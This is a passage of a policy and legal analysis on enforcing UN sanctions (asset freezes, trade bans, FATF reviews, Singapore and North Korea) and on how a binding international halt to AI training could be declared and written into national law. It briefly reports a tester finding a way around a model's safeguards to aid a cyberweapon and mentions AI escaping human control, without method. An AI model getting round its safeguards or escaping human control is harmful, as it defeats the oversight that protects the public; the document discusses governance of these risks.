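The Iran dates show when governments changed their law, but a freeze also depends on banks finding the accounts and officials checking that they did. The best evidence on this comes from reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards for these freezes. The reviews suggest that just over half of countries have adequate laws for freezing money linked to weapons programmes, but only about one in six gets good results. There is much less evidence on trade bans and arms embargoes, and the Security Council has lost one of its main sources of it since 2024.

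### What "without delay" means

Two of FATF's 40 recommendations on financial crime deal with UN asset freezes. *Recommendation 6*, as published by FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, covers terrorism. It requires countries to freeze "without delay" the assets of anyone listed under resolution 1267 and its successors, and of anyone they have listed on their own under resolution 1373. Countries must also stop others from giving these people money, directly or indirectly. Recommendation 7 sets similar duties for people the UN lists over weapons of mass destruction.

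FATF's glossary defines "without delay" as ideally within a matter of hours of the UN listing, because the aim is to stop the money from leaving. For names that a government lists itself, the period starts when the government has reasonable grounds to suspect someone. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) allowed 24 hours for passing on a UN listing. All five EU listings compared earlier were late by that standard.

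Officials from other countries carry out these evaluations. They rate the law and the powers it gives on a scale from non-compliant to compliant. They separately rate results, such as whether banks understand their duties and whether supervisors punish failures, on a scale from low to high.

### Good laws, weaker results

Of the 194 countries and territories assessed by April 2025, 26 had laws that fully complied with Recommendation 7, which covers UN sanctions on proliferation financing, according to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). Another 89 complied only partially or not at all, which leaves 79 that largely complied. Only 16 per cent earned one of the top two marks for how effectively they applied these sanctions. Among FATF's 38 members the share was 45 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the 156 that belong only to its regional bodies.

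Part of that difference may come from the test, which requires a country to demonstrate results. That is hard for a small island with few banks and no trade with North Korea. The marks for results also vary in age, and some are many years old, because FATF began publishing reports under the old method in 2014 and was still doing so in 2026. The April 2025 count came before the UN's Iran list returned, so it does not cover how countries handled it.

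A country can improve its law much faster than its results. In 2019, evaluators said Turkey had to "fundamentally improve" its ability to freeze assets without delay (FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*). Two years later, FATF's *Turkey's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) raised its mark on Recommendation 6 from partially to largely compliant. By September 2026, a new evaluation had found Turkey compliant or largely compliant on 38 of the 40 recommendations, but had given it only moderate marks for results in eight of eleven areas (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*).

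A table in FATF (2025) shows that Albania went from partially to fully compliant on Recommendation 6 between its 2018 evaluation and a 2023 update, while its effectiveness ratings stayed the same. Follow-up reviews normally re-examine only the law, so the unchanged ratings do not prove that nothing changed in Albanian banks.

### Singapore: automatic law, late emails

Singapore is a useful test because its law is about as fast as Switzerland's. When the UN adds a name to the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, the name automatically enters a schedule to Singapore's terrorism financing act, and the freeze begins the following day. Singapore is 12 or 13 hours ahead of New York, so when the committee approves a name in the afternoon, it is already the next day in Singapore, and the rule causes little or no delay.

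Assessors who visited Singapore in July 2025 rated its law well but found that firms sometimes learned of listings late. The automatic freeze has little effect at a firm until it learns of the listing. Singapore's mission in New York tells the foreign ministry, which tells the central bank and the other supervisors. The central bank posts the change online and alerts subscribers, including every bank. Some lawyers, estate agents and jewellers instead rely on an email from their own supervisor. Delays were a particular problem for listings made on a Friday, and spot checks found cases where the news took more than 24 hours to arrive. In February 2025, central bank officials did not receive the UN's alerts even though they had subscribed to them.

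Singapore froze nothing under the Al-Qaida list during the period the assessors examined. They called it "implausible" that a financial centre managing about $6 trillion had found no listed person's money and had reported only one false match. Firms did report and suspend eleven suspicious transactions that seemed connected to listed people, but investigators had too little identifying information to go further. The assessors wanted them to look harder at who really owned the companies and accounts involved.

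The assessors' suspicion is reasonable, but a total of zero frozen assets is hard to interpret. People on the Al-Qaida list have good reason not to keep money in their own names at a Singapore bank, and if the risk of a freeze keeps them away, there will be no assets to freeze.

Singapore had frozen about S$4 million ($2.9 million) belonging to 16 people on its own list under resolution 1373. Assets are much easier to find when the security service has already investigated or detained their owners, and the total included flats, insurance policies and compulsory pension savings. Even this total is a poor measure of effort, because it rose in some years when Singapore had added nobody to the list. The increases came from COVID support that the government had paid to all citizens, including those whose assets it had frozen.

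National listing can also be slow. In May 2019, Singapore's security service detained a money changer who had given money to a foreign militant group. He went on the national list only in May 2020, and the authorities then froze assets worth S$1.9 million by the end of 2023. Detention kept him from using the money himself, but until he was listed, the law did not stop someone else from moving it for him. The assessors found no case of this in Singapore but called the gap a significant shortcoming.

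FATF rated Singapore's law "largely compliant" with both recommendations and its results "moderate" on both. In 2016, its rating for results on weapons-related sanctions was "substantial", according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. The lower rating does not necessarily mean that enforcement got worse, because FATF's current method puts more weight on results than the one it used in 2016.

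### Trade bans and the North Korea panel

FATF's ratings on UN sanctions cover only asset freezes. A country could earn the top rating on both recommendations while its exporters broke an arms embargo, because the standards do not cover bans on selling a type of goods. Freezes are also easier to check than embargoes, because banks keep records, answer to a supervisor and compare customers with a list of names, whereas customs officers have to work out what is in a container and where it will end up.

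For other measures, the Security Council relies partly on governments' own reports. Resolution 2270, the North Korea resolution that Switzerland took 77 days to apply, called on every state to report within 90 days on what it had done. Many states have filed such reports late or never. Because the resolution used the words "calls upon", a government can argue that it had no duty to report. A state may also fail to report only because its foreign ministry is small and short of staff. The American reports on Rhodesian chrome showed that reporting on time does not prove compliance.

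A panel of experts provided more independent evidence on North Korea from 2009. It documented tankers transferring fuel to North Korean ships at sea, and deliveries of refined petroleum far above the UN's annual limit of 500,000 barrels. By its last report, in March 2024, it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that had brought in about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal that month, as it later did with the Iran panel, and the panel on North Korea stopped work at the end of April.

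In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. The team publishes reports on breaches but works outside the UN and has no mandate from the Council. Governments that dislike its findings can dismiss it as a group of North Korea's opponents. That was harder with the panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts. Meanwhile, evasion has grown. According to FATF's 2025 report, North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency company ByBit in February 2025. That is half of what the panel estimated it had stolen over seven years.

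Expert panels and prosecutors can prove that a breach happened, but they cannot tell how many others they missed. Counting prosecutions can therefore make a country that investigates look worse than one that does not. From 2020 to mid-2025, Singapore convicted 22 people and eight companies in cases connected with North Korea. Several had supplied wine, perfume or watches, which UN sanctions ban as luxury goods. Others had sold bottled drinks such as strawberry milk, which broke Singapore's wider ban on trade with North Korea. In two investigations into fuel transfers at sea, suspects destroyed computers or rewrote a ship's records, so prosecutors charged them with obstructing justice instead of breaking sanctions.

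Singapore's penalties were light for the money involved. Prison terms ran from eight days to just over a year, and the largest fine on a company that had supplied luxury goods was S$311,000. FATF concluded that such penalties would not deter others. It also noted that Singapore had never prosecuted anyone for breaking an asset freeze under the North Korea sanctions, although financial firms and other businesses had filed 732 reports in five years of suspicious transactions connected with North Korea.

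### Missing, late and unenforced laws

A listed person can keep using their money if the country has no law against it, if the law comes late, or if nobody enforces it. These failures need different remedies, and some are easier to detect in the available records than others.

FATF's rating of a country's law is a good guide to whether a law is missing. It is less useful for detecting delays, because assessors visit only once in several years and may find a complete set of regulations that took far too long to make. Finding Australia's three-year delay over the Haiti sanctions requires comparing the date of the resolution with that of the regulations. Nobody seems to do this systematically for all UN members.

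The marks states receive for results are the main evidence of weak enforcement. In Singapore, supervisors found 83 failings in how firms applied terrorism sanctions between 2020 and 2024, and mostly responded with reprimands. One dealer in precious stones or metals checked a customer against the national list only after the sale and found the customer on it. The dealer reported the sale, and the ministry in charge considered that an appropriate response.

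Enforcement is weakest where no supervisor routinely checks compliance. Foreign ship registries, such as those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have offices in Singapore where owners can register ships under those countries' flags. These offices must follow the North Korea sanctions, as must everyone else in Singapore, but the staff whom the assessors met knew very little about the sanctions. Some of the offices are inside embassies and may have diplomatic immunity, according to Singapore Law Watch.

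A standing law can prevent failures caused by missing or late legislation, but a state still needs inspectors to enforce some sanctions. An AI halt would need them from the start. Enforcing it would be more like enforcing the trade bans than the asset freezes, because officials would have to find out what computers were being used for, which they couldn't learn from a list of names.

### Freezes that go too far

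Governments that fear a bad evaluation and banks that fear a fine both have a reason to freeze too much. The simplest mistake is to confuse one person with another. The American credit agency TransUnion once compared customers with the US Treasury's sanctions list by first and last name alone, without checking dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match. He sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2021. Firms that screen customers against UN names can make the same mistake.

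The eleven suspended transactions in Singapore may include similar errors. Investigators could not establish who the customers were, so they either let a listed person go or held up a stranger's payment, and the statistics do not show which. Banks and border officials correctly identified most of the people discussed earlier, such as Youssef Nada and Abousfian Abdelrazik, whose complaint was that the reasons for listing them were weak.

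Banks also turn away lawful business. The managing director of Wee Tiong, a Singapore trading company, sold sugar to North Korean customers but stopped before Singapore banned all trade with the country. He falsified invoices because he feared that banks would drop the company if they knew about these buyers. A court fined him S$210,000 for the false accounts, not for the sales. He was probably right about the banks, because a bank earns little from one sugar trader and could lose far more by misjudging a customer.

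Aid organisations face the same caution in places where listed groups control territory. FATF (2026) announced that its members had changed Recommendation 6 in June 2026 so that sanctions would not block the money and goods needed for humanitarian work. FATF also reminds governments of resolution 2761 of 2024, which deals with humanitarian exemptions from UN asset freezes. Its assessors check whether a country burdens charities too heavily. In Singapore they were mostly satisfied, although some charities complained that permits to raise money for foreign causes came too slowly after disasters. But the ratings don't include a count of people whose money a bank froze by mistake, so a government gets more credit for catching a listed person than for avoiding these mistakes.

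The delays in Singapore affected removals as well as new listings, and a bank that has not heard of a removal will keep refusing the customer even though the law no longer requires it to. In September 2024 Singapore took 20 people off its own terrorism list, under a procedure for people whom the authorities consider rehabilitated and no longer a threat. It then put them on a confidential list for banks and other firms so that they would remain under supervision. Their assets are no longer frozen, but if a bank refuses one of them an account, that person has no public entry to challenge.

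## Who could declare an AI halt that binds states

The standing laws described so far apply once the Security Council adopts a resolution or one of its committees lists a name. A law for an AI halt would need a similar trigger from outside the country, and none exists. The Security Council could supply one under its present powers, but the United States opposes international control of AI and can veto it. A new treaty could create a body to order a halt, but its orders would bind only the states that joined, and most existing UN sanctions laws would not cover them.

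### A threat to the peace without a country

Before ordering a halt, the Council would have to determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that AI development threatens the peace. Most such findings concern a country or an armed group, but this one would concern a technology that private companies are developing lawfully. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide freedom to decide what counts as one, and it has made a finding of this general kind before. In 1992 it declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and it relied on the same finding in 2004, according to a briefing paper by Chatham House, a British research institute.

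The Council has discussed AI several times without taking that step. At a debate in September 2025, speakers warned that misuse of AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. A year later Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the Council that no country alone could contain AI that escapes human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper from New York University, still calls the meaning of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". The paper points out that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be proven.

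Article 41, on measures short of armed force, seems broad enough to allow a ban on a kind of research. The Council has restricted access to knowledge before, by limiting what Iranians and North Koreans could study abroad. A lawyer could object that those limits were sanctions on states that had broken the rules, whereas a halt would also apply to states that had done nothing wrong. But the Council has used Article 41 for more than putting pressure on states. In 1993 it set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, and two years later the court's appeal judges ruled that Article 41 allowed this, although the article does not mention courts.

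### What happened after resolution 1540

The closest precedent for a worldwide order is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology, and existing treaties dealt mainly with governments rather than traffickers. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" prohibiting non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required states to refuse these actors any support and to control sensitive materials at home and at the border.

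The Council asked governments to report within six months on what they had done. By April 2006, almost two years after the vote, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. The number that had not reported fell to 37 by mid-2008 and 17 by the end of 2016. A government could file a report while its laws still had major gaps, so full compliance took longer. The Council initially gave the committee that monitors the resolution a two-year mandate, and has since extended it to 2032.

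The resolution's wording caused some of the delay. It required states to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", which sent the matter to parliaments, and it set no deadline. An AI halt worded the same way would probably take years to become law in the slower countries. An order to prohibit training runs above a stated size would leave states less to decide, and a standing law could put it into effect.

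A drafter who copied resolution 1540 would also copy its definition of a non-state actor, which excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. That definition makes sense for smugglers, but applied to AI it could exempt a laboratory that trained a model under a government licence or contract.

Governments describe the legal force of Resolution 1540 inconsistently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) that the resolution "calls on" states to strengthen their controls, although the Council wrote "decides" and "shall".

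### Can fifteen states legislate for the rest?

Marschik (2005) explains in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that until 2001 the Council's binding measures, even the inventive ones, arose from a particular conflict in a particular place. That year, Resolution 1373 on terrorist financing imposed general duties on every state with no end date, and Resolution 1540 did the same in 2004. Critics object that states make international law by consenting to it, usually in a treaty they have negotiated and can decline to join. In the debate before the 2004 vote, India warned that Council legislation could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote.

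Defenders reply that nothing in the Charter confines the Council to threats from one country or of limited duration. Hinojosa Martínez concluded from the Charter's history and governments' reactions to the resolutions that the Council does have a legislative capacity. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) argues more narrowly that the spread of weapons suits Council legislation because it is a carefully defined subject close to the Council's main task. On this view, the Council must still respect the Charter and the general principles of international law.

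The defenders have the better legal argument, and practice increasingly supports them. In 2014, for example, the Council ordered all states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. But the narrower case would help an AI halt only if the Council defined what it was banning, such as training runs above a certain size. The critics' point about consent also matters in practice, because governments that regard an order as illegitimate can be slow to carry it out.

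### The American veto and the Chinese position

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures. The United States could therefore veto a halt that applied to its own companies.

On 23 September 2026 the United States explained its view to the Council at a meeting on AI and international security that France had called. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about the risks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the American position as a rejection of international AI controls.

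Russia said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus. France wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain stressed that governments should act on safety and that the companies should be open. None of the five permanent members is reported to have asked for a binding halt.

China favours a larger role for the UN than the United States does. On 24 November its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged the Council to support the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The agency's fuller Chinese account, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), includes his call to keep AI always under human control. In the same speech he defended every country's right to peaceful technology, criticised "technological barriers" and asked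 for help for poorer countries to catch up. His support for UN governance falls well short of support for a halt, and a halt that left American limits on chip exports in place would fit the speech especially badly.

The Center on International Cooperation finds that the permanent members could not currently agree even on a new agenda item for AI. The elected members have shown more interest. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025. Of those four, only France has a veto.

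A serious accident might change some minds, as the exposure of the Khan network did in 2004. Even then, permanent members would worry that a halt with no expiry date could be lifted only by another resolution, which any one of them could veto.

### Two published designs

Several groups have drafted treaties that would bind states to an AI halt without the Council. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit known for its view that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text with commentary. Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, proposes a conditional treaty, under which training continues until experts find it too dangerous.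 *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contains the fuller version of this proposal.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When training must stop | Once the agreement is in force, for any run above a fixed size | When safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, and a technical body under it | A network of national AI safety institutes |
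| By what vote | Consensus, and each council member can veto the technical body | No rule given |
| On what evidence | The amount of computation, plus signs of dangerous abilities during monitored runs | Audits of the model, its security and its developer |
| What national law must do | Ban the runs, set up an agency and enact penalties for forbidden research | Make sure development pauses, and have cloud companies report on customers |

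The MIRI draft bans training runs that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before the run starts. The technical body can order a pause if a run shows worrying signs.

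Most of the halt therefore needs no later declaration, because states accept it when they join. The exception is an emergency power that lets the technical body's director-general lower the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Switzerland and Australia each took 75 days to apply the restored UN trade measures against Iran. In a country that had to make new regulations for each change, an emergency limit could expire before it bound any company.

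The consensus rule also lets the United States and China each block a finding against itself. The draft deals with this partly by letting states act alone. As a last resort, after steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, a state could sabotage or bomb facilities that were building superintelligence. The parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. Such a promise could not override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, and many governments reject self-defence against a threat that is still some way off.

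The conditional treaty requires less of governments at the start, because they need not agree that AI is already too dangerous. They agree to stop if their experts say it is. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, signatories would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. The 2025 version describes pausing development of the particular model that failed.

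Both versions rely heavily on the experts. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's safety institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They do not explain what happens if the British institute fails a model that the American one has passed. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, only five bodies that did similar work between them. If a treaty leaves this open, nobody can be sure whether a halt has been triggered, and companies would exploit that doubt in court.

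Other proposals set widely different thresholds. A draft UN treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, included in Scholefield and colleagues' review, sets a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which the parties would review at least once a year in Geneva. The campaign group PauseAI wants leaders to agree a treaty at a summit, with a threshold ten thousand times higher.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a halt last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A government would find these terms easier to sign and to abandon than those of the MIRI draft, which requires twelve months' notice and makes a departing state give up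 or disable its large chip clusters first.

### What a treaty body's order would lack

Article 25 of the Charter binds all 193 UN members to Security Council decisions, including those that voted against or had no vote. A treaty body can bind only the states that join its treaty. If the United States and China halted AI training but a third country did not, companies would have a reason to move to that country. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is hard to bind by either route because it is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

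A treaty body's order would also lack the priority that Article 103 gives to duties under the UN Charter. If the body told governments to stop selling chips to a state outside the treaty, that state could complain that they had broken a trade agreement. The main world trade agreement has an exception for action under the Charter, but governments following another treaty would have to rely on a more disputed exception for their own security interests.

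Ministers might have no power to act at home without a Security Council decision, because most of the standing laws described earlier depend on one.

A treaty can give an international body authority over states that vote against its decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party. National courts may still refuse to apply such decisions. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided the *Diggs* cases, rejected environmentalists' request to enforce a decision by the protocol's parties on how much of the pesticide methyl bromide the United States could use. The judges held that the decision was not law that American courts could apply, and they doubted that Congress could hand law-making to an international body in that way. An order to pause AI training would face the same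 argument unless Congress had written it into a statute.

The two routes could be combined if the Security Council endorsed an AI treaty in advance and ordered every UN member to obey any halt the treaty body called. The Council did something similar in 2015, when it agreed in advance to the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The permanent members would have to agree only once, before anyone knew whose training run would be stopped. One of them could still deny later that the halt had been validly triggered, as Russia and China did with the Iran snapback.

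### The Secretary-General's framework

The UN's current proposal is much more modest. On 23 November 2026, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

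These are many of the parts of the conditional treaty, without the power to stop anything. If governments built them, they could add that power later, much as they used a protocol to add binding limits on greenhouse gases to a general climate convention. Secretary-General Guterres cannot order a halt himself. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, and the Council then decides what to do. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

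### The case against a halt

Kratsios has a serious argument, because a halt would delay medicines and other benefits to prevent a disaster that may not come. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, and write that their agreement would give up useful AI, make the United States lose its lead, hurt industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think the danger of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, but readers who think extinction is far less likely will see mostly the drawbacks.

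The draft would also give governments uncomfortable powers. It forbids research that makes AI more capable for a given amount of computation, because better methods would otherwise soon make the limit on operations useless. Officials would interview researchers and watch where they worked. Scher and colleagues answer that a private company with a superintelligence would be a worse concentration of power. The strength of that answer again depends on how likely one thinks a company is to get one.

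Countries without large AI companies complain about who decides. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would set the limits for everyone. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared pools of computing power. A halt could also preserve the current ranking of countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower has less to copy as it catches up.

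Other sceptics expect a treaty to fail even if a halt is desirable. Scholefield and colleagues' review covers researchers who think great-power rivalry and slow ratification make a treaty impossible for now, and who would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. It also cites a 2022 study which found that most treaties had not achieved their aims, with trade and finance treaties the main exceptions.

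Gan's model gives the sceptics some support. It assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed training would need less and less time to reach the frontier at which the pause began, and its rival would have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last just under nineteen months.

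## What a standing law for an AI halt would have to say

No country has a law written for an international halt to AI training. If the Security Council ordered a halt, the laws that Canada, New Zealand, Australia, Sweden and Britain use for UN sanctions could probably stop a company's training run within the country. The American and EU laws probably could not. If a treaty body gave the order, almost none of these laws would apply. These conclusions are inferences from the wording of the statutes and from sanctions cases, because no court has considered whether any of these laws can be used to stop AI training.

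### A training run at home

Suppose the Council decided under Chapter VII that every state must prohibit training runs on its territory that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A company in Texas is halfway through a much larger run, using its own chips and American money.

If no foreign party were involved, the government would have to rely on the closing words of section 5 of the U.S. *United Nations Participation Act*, which cover property under American jurisdiction. It would still need "economic relations" to prohibit, and it is not clear that a company running its own software on its own machines has any.

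The government could try to prohibit the transactions the run depends on, such as buying electricity, since these are economic relations involving property in the United States. But if the closing words covered every such purchase, the condition about foreign countries would hardly matter, and courts usually avoid a reading that makes half a sentence pointless. The government would reply that Congress passed the section to let the country carry out Council decisions. The company still seems to have the better argument, especially since the tariff ruling of 2026.

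In the EU, a general training ban does not fit Article 215, but the EU Council could list AI companies by name and forbid anyone to supply them with chips or computing power. Under *Kadi*, each listed company could then demand the reasons and evidence for its listing, and any new company could train freely until the EU listed it. Article 352 would not provide a basis for a general ban because it excludes foreign policy aims, although its predecessor helped to support the Al-Qaida freezes in 2002.

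The "necessary or expedient" powers of the Canadian and New Zealand governments are broader, because they do not require a foreign party. *Ahmed* shows the risk of relying on such general words. But the men in that case could not buy food without a licence, and a company that has to switch off a training run has less claim to a judge's sympathy. If the resolution set an exact limit, ministers would also have less to add. Section 8 of the British act is similarly broad and has a similar weakness.

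| | If the Security Council orders a halt | If a treaty body orders a halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 1945 act covers cross-border dealings, but probably not a domestic run | The 1945 act does not apply |
| European Union | Article 215 covers outside dealings and named companies, but not a general ban | The same, because Article 215 does not depend on a UN decision |
| United Kingdom | Section 8 probably covers a domestic run | Ministers can use only ordinary sanctions, such as trade bans |
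| Canada | The UN act probably covers it, unless another Act conflicts | The UN act does not apply |
| New Zealand | The UN act probably covers it, even against another Act | The UN act does not apply |
| Australia | The UN act probably covers it, but heavy penalties need a separate declaration | The UN act does not apply |
| Sweden | A government decree probably covers it, if parliament then approves | The sanctions act does not apply unless the EU acts |
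| Switzerland | The Embargo Act is doubtful, so the cabinet might need its constitutional power | The same constitutional power might be available |
| Hong Kong | The Ordinance does not cover a run in Hong Kong | The Ordinance does not apply |

A new statute could cover both kinds of order by defining a "declaring body" as the Security Council or any treaty organisation named in a schedule. Parliament should control the schedule. If ministers could add to it without Parliament's approval, recognising a new organisation would be enough to create a power to close down an industry.

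In the United States, Congress would also have to avoid handing lawmaking to a foreign body, a concern the judges raised in the methyl bromide case. It could write the ban and the limit into the statute and have them take effect when the President finds that a declaration exists. Since *Field v. Clark* in 1892, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to make a rule depend on an event that the President must confirm.

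### How Washington withdrew two models in June 2026

The US government has already stopped people from using an AI model, and it did so within hours. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

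The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

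Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one this broad.

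The legal basis was weak in places. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

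A harder question is whether a reply from an AI model is an export at all. The rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that answers can still reveal the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of them. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. This suggests that a model's answers would not count either.

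In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

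The letter restricted access, so Anthropic could still train a successor. Commerce could use export controls against a training run only if something went abroad or to a foreigner. It could bar foreign staff from handling the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit with the law. That would disrupt a company that relies on foreign researchers, but one with enough American engineers could carry on. Commerce could move quickly in June because it was dealing with two named products of one company, much as a sanctions committee deals with a named target. It did not have to define a kind of AI and find out who was building it.

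Ten days before the letter, the President signed an executive order on reviewing new models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the order invites companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before release and states that it creates no compulsory licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, the President could not have imposed licensing without a statute, because courts would have stopped it. After the letter, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, described the review as voluntary "in name only".

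Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected to checks just before release because companies would press officials to finish quickly, and a model can leak or be misused inside a company before then. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). These assessments would also help with a halt, because officials would already know which companies were training large models, and where.

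### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block a dangerous model's deployment after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would also let the government block internal training if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". An administrative process set out in law would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

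He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve its next ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

This is the closest published proposal to the national law an AI halt would need, but it would not enforce one as written. An official would have to judge the risk of a particular run, and a company could show good test results and ask to continue. Because a halt would also stop runs that had passed every test, Congress would have to add that an international declaration is enough reason to stop a run. The waiting period could keep new models out of AI research for as long as a halt lasted, but companies could still train them. Amodei does not intend a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

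Sacks, now co-chair of the President's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits while makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a fair criticism of rules that would also apply to small models, but it has less force against a ban above a high limit, because a company well below the limit would have little or nothing to file. However, such a ban would not address the risks from small models that anyone can download and alter.

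Another critic would go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block training but expects disputed judgments under any procedure, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and would pause that research while governments negotiate an international deal. His group estimates from its model that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland's doubt about risk assessment is a good reason to base a halt on a measurable limit, such as the number of operations, even though that number is only a rough guide to danger.

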